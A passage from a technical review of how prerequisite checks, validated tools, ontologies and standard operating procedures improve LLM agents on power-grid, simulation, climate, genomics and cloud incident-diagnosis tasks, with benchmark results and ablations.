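C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* tools, and d(k) is the number of directed acyclic graphs that can connect those *k* tools. For zero to four tools, d(k) is 1, 1, 3, 25 and 543. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for two tools, the 666 mentioned earlier for four, and 32,282 for five. For the 108 tools in PowerDAG's main test, the total has about 1,900 digits.

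These totals somewhat overstate the number of distinct workflows. If A must finish before B and B before C, an extra arrow from A to C changes nothing, yet the formula counts the graphs with and without it separately. Counting each distinct ordering once reduces the total for four tools from 666 to 318. Rules can reduce it much further. If each tool after the first requires the one before it, five workflows remain, because the agent can only decide how far along the chain to go.

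The argument shows why a few rules can exclude so many wrong plans, but not how much they will help, because a model doesn't pick a workflow at random. A capable model already gives almost no probability to most of the workflows in the 1,900-digit count. The gain depends on how often the model would have chosen a workflow the rules exclude, which only an experiment can measure.

### Fixing the sequence in code

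For some studies, *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) sets the order of steps in code instead of leaving it to the model. The system, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives an agent 36 tools for the grid simulator OpenDSS and three "skills", for placing capacitors, analysing voltage violations and reducing overvoltage. Skills are usually folders of instructions, but each of these is a Python program that calls the tools in a set way once the model has chosen it.

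For everything else, the agent decides the order of the tools itself, and a call that fails returns a hint such as "load the circuit first". This resembles PowerDAG's message but comes only after an error. It would help an agent that tried to solve without a network, but not one that solved the wrong network, because that call would not fail. Liu and colleagues support their design with demonstrations in which the agent finished in under two minutes and produced the same numbers as a hand-written script. They give no pass rate for the same agent without the skills, so they have not measured how much the fixed sequences help.

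### Results on 150 queries

Badmus and Pandey compiled 200 expert-verified records covering ten common kinds of distribution-grid analysis. They archived 50 as exemplars and held out 150 as test queries. Ten models attempted every query once in each of six agent systems, for a total of 9,000 runs.

When GPT-5.5 ran PowerDAG, the system passed 98.0% of the queries. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind at 97.3%, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that a utility could run on its own computers, reached 92.7%. With each of the two smallest models, PowerDAG passed less than 17%.

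An ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes, separates the exemplars from the checks. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| System | Pass rate | Failures in 150 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (neither) | 77.3% | 34 |
| Exemplars only | 92.7% | 11 |
| Prerequisite checks only | 96.0% | 6 |
| Both | 98.0% | 3 |

The checks alone did slightly better than the exemplars alone, eliminating 28 of the 34 failures compared with 23. This suggests that GPT-5.5 usually chose the right analysis and lost most of its points by skipping a step or doing one out of order. If the two mechanisms worked independently, using both would leave about two failures. Three remained, so the mechanisms overlap only a little.

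The last step of the ablation is the least certain. The full system failed three fewer queries than the version with only the checks. Even if it fixed exactly three and broke none, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in four. The improvement from 34 failures to 3 is far too large to be explained by chance. For a strong model, the evidence for having at least one of the two mechanisms is much stronger than the evidence for adding exemplars to an agent that already has the checks.

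The first version of the PowerDAG paper gives more detail on weaker models and on cost. It used 30 queries, 82 tools and three runs per query. The sample queries it prints match PowerChain's.

| Model | ReAct | PowerChain | PowerDAG | Tokens per success, ReAct | Tokens per success, PowerDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% | 76.7% | 94.4% | 16,300 | 9,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.7% | 82.2% | 95.6% | 28,900 | 16,600 |
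| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 13,000 | 9,500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0% | 85.6% | 96.7% | 22,000 | 18,400 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 84.4% | 94.4% | 8,400 | 9,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 7,700 | 8,600 |

The weaker models gained the most. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did better with PowerDAG than GPT-5.2 did with ReAct. But exemplars didn't always help. GPT-OSS-120B passed slightly less often with PowerChain than with no exemplars.

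PowerDAG used fewer tokens per success than ReAct on the four weaker models and more on the two stronger ones. Its prompts are longer, so a single run usually uses more tokens. With GPT-4o mini, multiplying the tokens per success by the pass rate gives about 6,700 tokens for an average ReAct run and 8,500 for a PowerDAG run. PowerDAG still uses fewer tokens per success with that model because more than half of ReAct's runs fail. When a model already succeeds nearly nine times in ten, there are few failures to avoid, and the longer prompts add more tokens than they save. Two popular agent toolkits, LangChain and CrewAI, used far more, at about 111,000 and 920,000 tokens per success with GPT-4o mini.

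Pass rates in these tests depend heavily on the set-up. With PowerChain, GPT-4o mini scored between 47% and 67% in the PowerChain paper and 76.7% in this one. Comparisons between systems in the same table are therefore more reliable than comparisons across papers.

### What counts as a pass

A run passes PowerDAG's benchmark if it agrees with the expert's own workflow. According to the first version of the paper, the agent must make every call the expert made, with compatible arguments and in an order that respects the dependencies. It may make extra calls and swap calls that don't depend on each other. A run therefore fails if it reaches the right answer with a different tool, and it passes even if it copies an expert's mistake.

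This could favour PowerDAG, because exemplars show the agent which tools the experts prefer, and the supervisor's messages name some of them. Part of the gain might come from matching the experts' choices. PowerChain's results help test this, because it scored the numerical answer separately from the sequence of calls. On medium tasks, GPT-5 with tool descriptions got the expert's number in 82% of runs but never used the expert's exact sequence. A strict comparison of sequences would have scored all those runs as failures. Adding exemplars raised the share of correct numbers to 98%, so they did more than teach the agent to copy the experts' choices.

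A benchmark can also score an agent on whether its result is physically valid, regardless of whether it followed the expert's workflow. PowerAgentBench-SS (Mylonas, 2026) does this for steady-state grid studies, using a hidden evaluator to recompute the validity of each result. An unusual but sound workflow can pass such a test. Nobody has yet published PowerDAG's results on such a benchmark.

The archive and the test queries also cover the same ten kinds of analysis, and some exemplars closely match test queries. One exemplar from the PowerChain archive, which the first PowerDAG test reused, is a request for an L2 infeasibility study with transformer limits at 110%, one voltage range for most buses and another for three named buses, followed by plots of the voltages and the infeasible currents. One test query is for the same study and plots on the Stowe feeder, with limits at 115%, different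 voltage ranges and a partly different set of three buses. It also specifies the solver and two solver settings. An agent that has the exemplar needs to change the numbers and pass on the solver settings.

This is a fair test of routine utility work, because a utility's engineers repeat the same studies every week. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a kind of study missing from the archive. Retrieval could then return only exemplars of other studies, and the supervisor might have no rules for the tools involved. The obvious test would be to leave a whole family of analyses out of the archive, but Badmus and Pandey don't report results from one.

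Running each query only once mainly limits what the results show about reliability. An average over 150 queries is reasonably stable, but one run can't distinguish a query the agent always gets right from one it gets right half the time. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 airline customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but succeeded all five times on only 8.0% of the tasks. PowerDAG seems more consistent. In the first version's three-run test, its pass rate with GPT-4o mini was 94.4%, and this rose only to 96.7% when a query counted as solved if any of its three runs passed.

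### Prerequisite checks on airline and banking agents

In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues, who had no connection to PowerDAG, tested similar checks. The booking tools would carry out any well-formed request, including ones the airline's policy forbade. Of the agent's failures, 78% were silent, meaning the final booking was wrong but no tool had raised an error. The researchers added four checks, which compared each proposed change with the current booking and the policy. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran that test only once.

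Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which stopped cancellations that the policy didn't allow. It blocked 161 calls across the experiments, all of them correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. This is a reason to audit each mined rule separately in grid studies, since a high overall pass rate can hide a rule that mostly blocks legitimate calls.

The checks didn't help in a retail version of the test, where the pass rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The retail tools already rejected forbidden orders with an error, so there were few silent failures to catch. In a grid study, a rule that checks whether a network is loaded adds little, because the solver will usually raise an error if none is, but a rule can help catch last month's loads, which the solver will accept without an error.

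Blocking a call and explaining the block are also two different interventions. Reddy and colleagues note that their agent may have recovered partly because the refusal included the reason for it. The same may be true of PowerDAG, where the refusal message lists the missing tools. GPT-5.5 therefore reached 96.0% with checks alone while receiving parts of the experts' procedure through the refusals. An experiment with uninformative refusals would show how much of the gain comes from the block itself.

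*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested a single rule on a banking agent, that it must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. With the rule attached to the tools, none of the agent's 467 changes came before verification, but the pass rate rose only from 46.2% to 49.0%. The unguided agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had broken the rule in only 4.3% of tasks, so enforcing it could help little. In PowerDAG, by contrast, the unguided agent failed 23% of the queries, and the checks alone prevented most of those failures.

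Results depended heavily on where the code applied the rule. Lim and colleagues also built an agent that moved through fixed phases, such as verification and execution, with a limited set of tools in each. It broke the rule as often as the unguided agent (4.4% of tasks) because the code sometimes misidentified the conversation's phase. Its pass rate also fell to 20.0%. PowerDAG's supervisor avoids this problem by checking which calls have run.

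The banking tests also suggest why PowerDAG helped its two smallest models so little. Lim and colleagues tried three small open models with all the relevant documents already in the prompt. Most of their failures did not involve forbidden changes, because the models rarely got as far as changing anything. One of them, a small version of Gemma 4, reached the step limit in 82 of 92 runs, and in each of those it repeated an identical call at least five times. In one task it looked up the same customer by name 27 times. A prerequisite check has nothing to correct in such a run. If a model like this proposed a call too early in PowerDAG's first version, it would probably repeat the call, and the supervisor would then allow it.

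## Validated tools in simulation and climate analysis

The agents in the power-grid tests called tools that engineers had written, so they could go wrong mainly in the choice, order and settings of the calls. An agent that writes its own analysis code can also get the units, the averaging or the method wrong within a single step. Some research groups therefore don't let the model write analysis code. Experts write and check a set of tools that each perform one piece of the analysis, and the model decides only which to run, in what order and with what settings.

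### One question about a wing

Kitware, a company that helps develop ParaView, built a system in which a language model uses ParaView to study simulated airflow, and described it in August 2026 in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*. The model first plans by turning a question into a list of tool calls. Ordinary code then executes the calls in ParaView and returns numbers and pictures. Finally, the model interprets the numbers and may suggest a further analysis, which starts the cycle again. The model calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to describe their functions to a model and let it use them.

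The expert knowledge is in a file that Kitware calls an ontology. It has roughly 30 entries on airflow around wings and other bodies, each connecting something an engineer might look for with the measurements that reveal it. One entry covers flow separation, where air stops following the surface of a wing and the air closest to the surface starts to flow backwards.

| Field | Entry for flow separation | Meaning |
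|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | *flow_separation* | What the engineer is looking for |
| Indicators | *Cf_zero_crossing*, *reversed_BL_velocity* | Surface friction changes sign; air near the surface flows backwards |
| Tools | *show_forces*, *show_boundary_layer* | Measure the friction; measure the air speed at increasing heights above the surface |
| Follow-ups | *boundary_layer_profiles*, *upstream_transition_check* | Measure the air speed at more places; check whether the flow turned turbulent further upstream |
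| Significance | More drag, less lift, possible start of a stall | Why the engineer should care |

If an engineer asks, "Is there flow separation on the upper surface?", the model looks up the entry and plans to extract the skin friction along that surface, then find where it crosses zero. Friction is positive where the air nearest the surface flows towards the back of the wing and negative where it flows towards the front, so a change of sign marks the point of separation.

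Kitware's tool first has to find the friction data. The flow simulators FUN3D and OpenFOAM store friction under different names, *Cf* and *wallShearStress* respectively, so a script written for FUN3D files could return an empty or wrong result on OpenFOAM files without raising an error. The tool picks the right name from a list it contains, then returns the positions where the friction changes sign.

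In the model's output in Kitware's walkthrough, the flow separates 72% of the way from the front edge to the back edge and reattaches at 85%. The output also includes a recommendation from the entry's follow-ups to measure air speeds just before and after that stretch. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real run.

Kitware did measure the effect of smoothing in a second example, which uses topological analysis to find the peaks, valleys and passes in a quantity such as pressure. The simulation's mesh leaves small ripples that look like real features, so the ontology puts a smoothing step before the count. On the pressure field of a wing, the tool found 342 such points without smoothing and 213 with it. An agent that counted before smoothing would get an inflated number and no error message. Adding topological analysis to the system took a 60-line ontology and about 400 lines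 of Python.

### Which coding errors disappear

Kitware argues for this design using the four classes of coding error that Zhao and colleagues identified. The design rules out two of them. The model can't invent a function because it can only choose from a fixed list, and it can't load the wrong component because each tool already contains the components it needs. Missing parameters become less common because the tools have default settings and look up field names automatically. The model can still choose the wrong strategy by running a tool that works correctly but answers a different question.

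Parameters caused an error even in Kitware's own demonstration. A 32-billion-parameter model, running on a local computer with 38 tools, correctly planned to find the critical points of the pressure field and draw streamlines from them. But its first call returned nothing because it requested a field named "Pressure", which was named "p" in the file. Fixed tools prevent this kind of error only if every tool resolves names reliably.

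Kitware also expects the ontology to prevent some wrong strategies by restricting the plan to sequences an expert would accept, but its own experiment does not support this expectation.

### What the ontology changed

In *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, Kitware compared GPT-4o mini's tool choices with experts' answers, with and without the ontology. The ontology made no measurable difference to which tools the model selected. Kitware attributes this to the tool descriptions already being sufficient. In the power-grid tests, by contrast, exemplars improved an agent's choices among 108 tools, possibly because those workflows were longer and their descriptions left out more of what an engineer knows.

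The ontology greatly affected how the model interpreted results. Kitware asked the model 34 multiple-choice questions and varied how it supplied the relevant knowledge.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No ontology | 14 of 34 | 0.41 |
| The whole ontology, in reply to a lookup | 19 of 34 | 0.56 |
| The information inside a tool response, for the model to find | 25 of 34 | 0.74 |
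| Only the relevant fact, placed directly in its context | 31 of 34 | 0.91 |

Many of the errors concerned the shape factor, a number that describes how air speed changes with height just above a surface. A value of about 1.4 indicates turbulent flow, about 2.6 smooth (laminar) flow, and more than 3 separation. Without the ontology, GPT-4o mini called both laminar and separated flow "turbulent". With the correct ranges in its context, it classified nearly all the cases correctly. Across the 34 questions, giving the model the relevant fact corrected 18 wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It made no difference on the topology questions, most of which the model could already answer.

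Kitware tested only one old model, and a newer one may already know the ranges. The test was also easy once the model had the right fact. If the context states that a value above 3 means separation, the model can classify a value of 3.5 by doing little more than comparing the two numbers. The 0.91 score therefore measures how well the model classifies values after something else has found the relevant fact. In Kitware's system, each tool result names the ontology entry that applies to it, and a lookup returns only that entry.

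Results can also fall outside the ranges. When Kitware ran its tools on a simulated wing, the shape factor came out at about 2, which fits neither turbulent nor laminar flow. Another field showed that the flow was turbulent. The mesh had only three or four cells across the layer of slowed air, too few to measure the layer's shape, so the mesh had distorted the value. A list of ranges could not have revealed this, but an expert could add a follow-up instruction for the agent to check the mesh.

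### ESFlow and the comparison with free code

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung compare their climate data system, ESFlow, with a language model that writes its own scripts. Kitware did not make this comparison for its system. ESFlow has 24 tools for analysing rivers and land in E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. The tools contain about 5,000 lines of Python, which the language model does not see. It reads a catalogue of each tool's purpose, settings and outputs, and writes a workflow as a plain-text list of steps. A program checks the list against the catalogue and runs it. If a step fails, the program skips every later step that depends on it.

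The researchers set seven tasks. The simplest takes three steps and summarises the flow of six rivers, including the Amazon and the Danube. The hardest takes 23 steps and compares the rainfall, evaporation and runoff of six river basins with observations. Six models attempted each task four times with ESFlow and four times by writing a Python script, for a total of 168 runs of each kind. For the script runs, the models received the file locations, variable names and grid structure. If a run crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to repair its work.

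A run succeeded only if its numbers exactly matched a hand-made reference. A failure was silent if the numbers were different but plausible, and obvious if any specialist would reject the output.

| Outcome | ESFlow, first attempt | Free code, first attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Free code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 | 9 | 143 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 27 | 8 | 66 |
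| Obvious failure | 0 | 21 | 3 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 111 | 14 | 50 |

Of the three strongest models tested with ESFlow, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each succeeded in all 28 first attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 27. The two weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, completed most of the shorter tasks but crashed on the two longest.

Of the 61 crashed scripts that the models got running, 39 became silent failures, giving wrong answers that looked right, and only six became successes. The three strongest models accounted for 26 of the 39. Most of the new silent failures came from wrong averaging or a wrong choice of method. ESFlow's tools already contain the averaging and the method for each step. When an ESFlow run crashes, the model has usually connected two steps wrongly or given a bad setting, and the error message helps it fix the mistake.

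Different models often made the same mistake. On the river-flow task, five of the six models averaged daily flows into monthly ones before looking for extremes, which smooths out flood peaks. On another task, several converted the units of the simulated evaporation but not those of the observations. Using a second model to check the first one's script might therefore not help, because it could fail to flag the same wrong method.

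All eight of ESFlow's silent failures came from one model, o4-mini, and most came from one misreading. Asked to analyse 1985–1989, it entered the years as [1985, 1989], so the tool, working correctly, processed two years of data instead of five. It made this mistake in all four runs of the 13-step water-balance task. The workflow and the tools were all valid, so they could not reveal the error. Comparing the number of years loaded with the number requested would have caught it.

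The catalogue also caused errors during development. When it listed several evaporation datasets without the name of the variable inside each file, every model guessed the wrong name. Zhou and colleagues reduced the list to one dataset per variable and added the names, and all the models then chose the correct name.

The size of ESFlow's advantage is uncertain. In the journal's public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026), one referee asked whether the models that wrote code could call the same 24 tools. The description of the test suggests that they couldn't, so the comparison combines two advantages, ready-made tools and a restricted way of connecting them. A script that imported the tools might have done nearly as well as ESFlow, and testing one would show how much the restriction contributes.

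The referee also asked how the researchers had validated the tools and whether the same tools had produced the reference answers. If so, an error in a tool would appear in both the reference and the ESFlow result, and the run would count as a success. Exact matching also counts a script as a silent failure when it uses a different but defensible method. One GPT-5 script treated coastal grid cells as all land, and its basin averages were 1–2% away from the reference. That was a real mistake, but the referee wanted to know whether anyone had checked each such case individually.

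These objections affect the counts of successes and silent failures more than the counts of crashes. Two-thirds of the scripts crashed on the first attempt, compared with 14% of the ESFlow workflows, and the choice of reference answer cannot explain that difference. The scripts might have crashed less often if the models had been able to inspect the data first, as coding agents normally do.

### Expert skills and a fixed generator

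Balis and colleagues restrict the model further than ESFlow does, since ESFlow lets the model decide the structure of the workflow. In their system for genetic studies, the model only fills in a form, called an intent, with the populations, chromosomes, genome regions and type of analysis. Ordinary code, called the generator, then builds the workflow from the form. Experts supply the third layer, called skills, which are short documents with instructions for translating a scientist's words into valid entries.

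The generator builds a workflow from the form and from measurements of data and computing power. The same inputs always produce the same workflow, so if two runs differ, the form or the measurements must have changed. A geneticist can check the form without reading code. The system asks for approval before it downloads anything and again before it runs the analysis.

The skills roughly doubled the share of requests that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated correctly, but more skills weren't always better. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, translated 27.4% correctly with no skills, 70.7% with the two that list codes and coordinates, and 62.0% with all five. On requests that left out a necessary detail, its score fell from around 40% without skills to 13% with all five. Kitware's small model also gained far less from the whole ontology than from one relevant fact.

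Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the 150 test requests, which a genomics specialist then checked. This could have favoured Claude slightly, because a model may interpret its own phrasing more easily.

A skill can also save computing resources. One of the five recommends downloading only the part of a chromosome that a study needs. Across six regions, this cut the download from 21.6 GB to 1.69 GB, or by 92%. But the sizes given in the skill don't match those in the test. According to the skill, the HLA region, a group of immune-system genes, takes 50 MB instead of 943 MB for the whole chromosome. In the test, it took 1.57 GB instead of 13 GB. One set of figures may describe compressed data. The partial download is much smaller in both sets, but an agent that used the skill's figure to reserve disk space would reserve about a thirtieth of what it needed.

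Balis and colleagues ran three requests from start to finish with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The forms were correct, and none of the 220 resulting computing tasks failed. The language model took less than 15 seconds per request. The researchers did not test a model that builds the workflow itself, so their experiments measure the contribution of the skills but not that of the fixed generator.

### Flexibility against determinism

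A form with only a few fields is easy to check, but it can't describe a study its designers didn't foresee. Tests on more varied work show the drawback of such limits. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on 15 ParaView tasks, running each task ten times. ParaView-MCP, which can only call a fixed set of ParaView functions, scored 30.5 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code, which writes and runs its own scripts, scored 66.4 with the same model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 69.0 with GPT-5.2.

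The coding agents read more tokens to do this, about 346,000 per task for Claude Code and about 775,000 for Codex, compared with 147,000 for ParaView-MCP. Vonderhorst and colleagues caution that the agents differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the tools alone. ParaView-MCP also offers functions without an ontology or any other expert procedure, so its low score is stronger evidence against tools alone than against tools with expert guidance.

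Gorski, Liu and Wang (2026) found the opposite ranking with *TopoPilot*, which performs topological analysis with pre-written tools. Its code rejects invalid sequences, and a second model reviews each workflow before it runs. In 2,000 simulated conversations, TopoPilot succeeded more than 95% of the time, while a version without the full set of checks succeeded less than half the time. TopoPilot was also more accurate than Claude Code and Codex on similar prompts, and used less time and fewer tokens.

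The choice of tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. Gorski and colleagues chose prompts that matched what TopoPilot can do, after an earlier benchmark had included many tasks it can't do, such as reading unsupported file formats. A purpose-built set of tools can beat a general coding agent on the tasks it covers, but it loses that advantage on a wider range of tasks.

In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off by rating 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on flexibility and determinism. Flexibility measures how directly a conversation can determine what runs. Determinism measures how strictly the system checks a plan before running it, and whether someone can replay the same plan later. Chat-based systems that generate code were flexible but weak on determinism, and workflow systems such as Galaxy and Nextflow were the reverse.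 No system reached the top of both scales. Only OpenAI's tool-calling interface and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate scored at least 3.5 on each. Both allow free conversation but check every tool call against a formal description of its inputs.

The trade-off is partly a product of the definitions, as Strickland and colleagues acknowledge. To score 5 for flexibility, a system must let conversation drive actions with "minimal structural constraint", and to score 5 for determinism it must have an explicit, checked workflow, so a system could hardly score 5 on both. Language models assigned the scores, in 15 sessions with three model families. Their scores agreed closely, but models that read the same public documentation could agree and still be wrong about how a system behaves.

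Strickland and colleagues believe a system could come closer to having both if the model discussed and planned freely but nothing ran until ordinary code had checked the entire workflow. Checking each call separately isn't enough. In their example, one step loads a dataset and the next trains a model to predict certain columns. Both calls may be valid even if the dataset lacks those columns. Strickland's team has not yet measured how well such a system works in practice. Most of the team work for Intellegens, a software company that recruited the 18 industrial researchers they interviewed from its own customers. One interviewee, a materials scientist, estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small changes. A fixed library would suit that work well.

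### Requests the tools do not cover

For the remaining quarter, a strictly controlled system has to refuse the request or pass it to someone who can add a tool. Existing systems don't always do either. When a phenomenon isn't in Kitware's ontology, the model plans from general knowledge, though it still uses the validated tools. Zhou and colleagues report that some models build a workflow from whatever ESFlow contains, even when the request is outside its scope. Such a workflow can run correctly without answering the user's request. Balis and colleagues included 30 requests with invalid terms, such as gene names outside the system's vocabulary. With all the skills available, the best model handled only 60% of them correctly.

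A compromise is to let the model write only the parts that no tool covers, and check the result. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) applies this approach to GEOS, a program that simulates carbon dioxide stored underground. A GEOS input file can draw on about 275 types of element with nearly 3,000 settings. Fixed rules build the parts they can, such as the initial pressure at each depth, and the model writes the rest.

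Documentation and examples raised the number of structurally valid files from 5 in 20 to 20 in 20. But a valid file can describe the wrong experiment, for instance if it assigns a plausible permeability to the wrong layer of rock. To be accepted, a simulation also had to finish, pass physical checks and match the request. All 20 attempts met all these requirements only when the fixed rules prepared everything they could.

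Taverniers and colleagues also found that a model can damage parts of a file that already work. During development, a model rewrote a whole input file to get rid of some warnings. The rewrite removed the warnings but also the instruction that started the solver, so GEOS exited without simulating anything. When their system repairs an existing file, it now allows only local edits, checks that the required parts are still there, and passes the problem to a person after a limited number of attempts.

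If the same kind of request recurs, it makes more sense to add a tool. A language model can draft one, and Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert can check it with a handful of tests, because a single tool does much less than a complete analysis script. The expert must then maintain the tool. Kitware had to change one when ParaView 6.1 moved one of its functions, and the failed call made the problem easy to notice. If a new version of a climate model changes what an output means but not its name, the tool will still run but give wrong results in every workflow that uses it. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the library to a specific release of the climate model and regularly rerunning the tools on data with known answers.

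## Operating procedures in cloud incident diagnosis

A large website usually consists of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. When one of them fails, the first errors often appear in another. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an online shop's cart began returning errors although nothing was wrong with the cart. A configuration fault had cut the inventory service off from the programs that do its work, so the cart's calls to inventory failed. Root cause analysis means tracing such errors back to the component that failed and finding out how it failed.

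Engineers mostly work from metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor use or requests per minute. Logs are the messages each program writes as it runs. Traces record which service called which and how long each call took. In the inventory case, the cart's logs showed refused connections and inventory's request count fell to zero, but inventory reported no errors.

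### Why unguided agents wander

An agent that investigates without a set procedure can go wrong in many ways. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flow-of-Action* that it may have hundreds of tools, and that several next steps can look reasonable after the same observation. If the agent misreads one result, the rest of its investigation can go in the wrong direction.

It's also hard for an agent to know when to stop. A power-flow study is finished once the agent has checked the voltages, but in an outage many components look abnormal at once, most of them because of a fault elsewhere. In tests by Pei and colleagues with GPT-4-Turbo, ReAct stopped after about 11 steps on average and often identified the wrong component as the cause. Reflexion, a method in which the agent reviews its failed attempts and tries again, took 28 steps and did worse, probably because it mostly reflected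 on wrong paths.

### How Flow-of-Action uses an SOP

Flow-of-Action, built by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the agent a store of SOPs and a store of past incidents. Each SOP has a name and a list of steps. Each past incident has a description of its symptoms and the type of fault behind them. The agent uses them through five tools:

1. *match_sop* compares a description of the fault with the names of the SOPs, using embeddings, and returns the closest ones above a minimum similarity.
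2. *generate_sop* asks a language model to write a new SOP if nothing is similar enough, with existing SOPs as examples.
3. *generate_sop_code* turns the steps of the SOP into a program.
4. *run_sop* runs the program.
5. *match_observation* looks for past incidents that resemble the result, which may suggest a more specific fault and another SOP.

Pei and colleagues turn standard operating procedures (SOPs) into code because a model that works through written steps one at a time tends to react to the latest result and lose track of the procedure. A program runs every step in order and takes one tool call instead of many. If it crashes, the agent rewrites it, but this won't catch errors that don't cause a crash, such as a query for the wrong service's metrics.

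The agent is a team of language models with different instructions. Before each step, an ActionAgent proposes several actions and a reason for each. A fixed rule adds the next tool in the sequence, so *generate_sop_code* is always an option after *generate_sop*. A JudgeAgent decides whether the evidence already identifies the root cause and, if so, adds *Speak*, the action that reports a diagnosis. The MainAgent then chooses from this set, which has five actions by default. The CodeAgent writes the programs, and the ObAgent reads the matching past incidents and suggests a fault type.

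The MainAgent can depart from the sequence, or keep investigating after the JudgeAgent accepts the findings. The procedure is therefore only advisory, except when the agent runs an SOP's program, whose steps are fixed.

### One fault from alert to diagnosis

Suppose an online shop's payment service loses its network connection. Customers see errors at checkout, and the monitoring system reports a network problem. Flow-of-Action's SOPs go from general to specific, so *match_sop* first returns a general one for network problems. The CodeAgent turns this SOP into a program that checks traffic to every service and collects the failed calls. The results show that calls to the payment service are failing and its traffic has dropped to zero.

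This could be a crash or a broken connection. *match_observation* finds past incidents with the same pattern, and the ObAgent suggests a network partition, in which one part of the network can't reach another. The agent searches for an SOP with that name. The SOP's program finds that the payment service is still running but no other service can reach it. The JudgeAgent adds *Speak* to the options, and the MainAgent reports a network partition at the payment service. An agent without the SOPs might have stopped at checkout, where the errors first appeared.

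### What the SOPs contributed

Pei and colleagues tested the system on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google with more than ten services. They used a fault-injection tool to create 90 incidents of nine types: overloaded processors, overloaded memory, unreachable pods (the units in which services run), and six network faults, such as delays, lost packets and partitions. They scored the location and type of the fault separately, with the formula

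accuracy = (correct causes named − 0.1 × incorrect causes named) / actual causes

An agent could name up to three causes, so one right answer and two wrong ones still scored 0.8. The percentages below therefore overstate how often an engineer would have received only the correct answer.

| System | Model | Location | Type | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K8sGPT | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.1% | 11.1% | – |
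| HolmesGPT | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.1% | 11.1% | – |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4-Turbo | 36.0% | 29.2% | – |
| ReAct | GPT-4-Turbo | 47.7% | 23.3% | 10.8 |
| Reflexion | GPT-4-Turbo | 33.7% | 24.4% | 28.1 |
| Flow-of-Action | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.2% | 53.9% | 18.8 |
| Flow-of-Action | GPT-4-Turbo | 70.9% | 57.1% | 15.1 |

K8sGPT and HolmesGPT are open-source diagnosis tools, and each could handle only one of the nine fault types. In chain of thought, the model reasons through the problem in writing. Both models were already dated when the paper appeared in February 2025, but the comparison is still interesting because the weaker model did better with SOPs than the stronger one did with ReAct.

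The ablations used GPT-3.5-Turbo and a limit of 20 steps.

| Version | Location | Type | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.2% | 53.9% | 18.8 |
| No SOPs | 8.6% | 22.1% | 20.0 |
| SOPs, but no instructions for using them | 15.1% | 39.9% | 19.8 |
| No set of candidate actions | 44.7% | 40.0% | 11.5 |
| No ActionAgent | 32.8% | 34.6% | 18.4 |
| No ObAgent | 40.1% | 28.7% | 19.3 |
| No JudgeAgent | 36.1% | 33.9% | 20.0 |

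Removing the SOPs hurt performance far more than removing any of the supporting agents. Without the SOPs, the system located fewer faults than plain ReAct did with the same model (13.1%), so the team of agents had little value of its own. The agent also rarely located the fault when it had the SOPs but no instructions to find one, turn it into code and run it. Without the JudgeAgent, every run reached the step limit, so the system depended heavily on that agent to tell it when to stop.

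The alerts made the system's task easier, though. According to Bi and colleagues, the alert in the original paper already included a fault type, such as "Network Issue", which the agent used to choose its SOP. Real alerts often contain only a symptom.

### A retest with 2026 models

Bi and colleagues rebuilt Flow-of-Action from its paper because the code wasn't public. They ran it with three inexpensive 2026 models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) on 90 incidents from eight public datasets, withholding the fault type. Flow-of-Action's first answer was right in 53.3% of cases. Without a procedure, the same models scored 65.3% when given a summary of the evidence in a single prompt and 72.8% when they could query the data themselves. Codex reached 77.2% with the two models tested on it.

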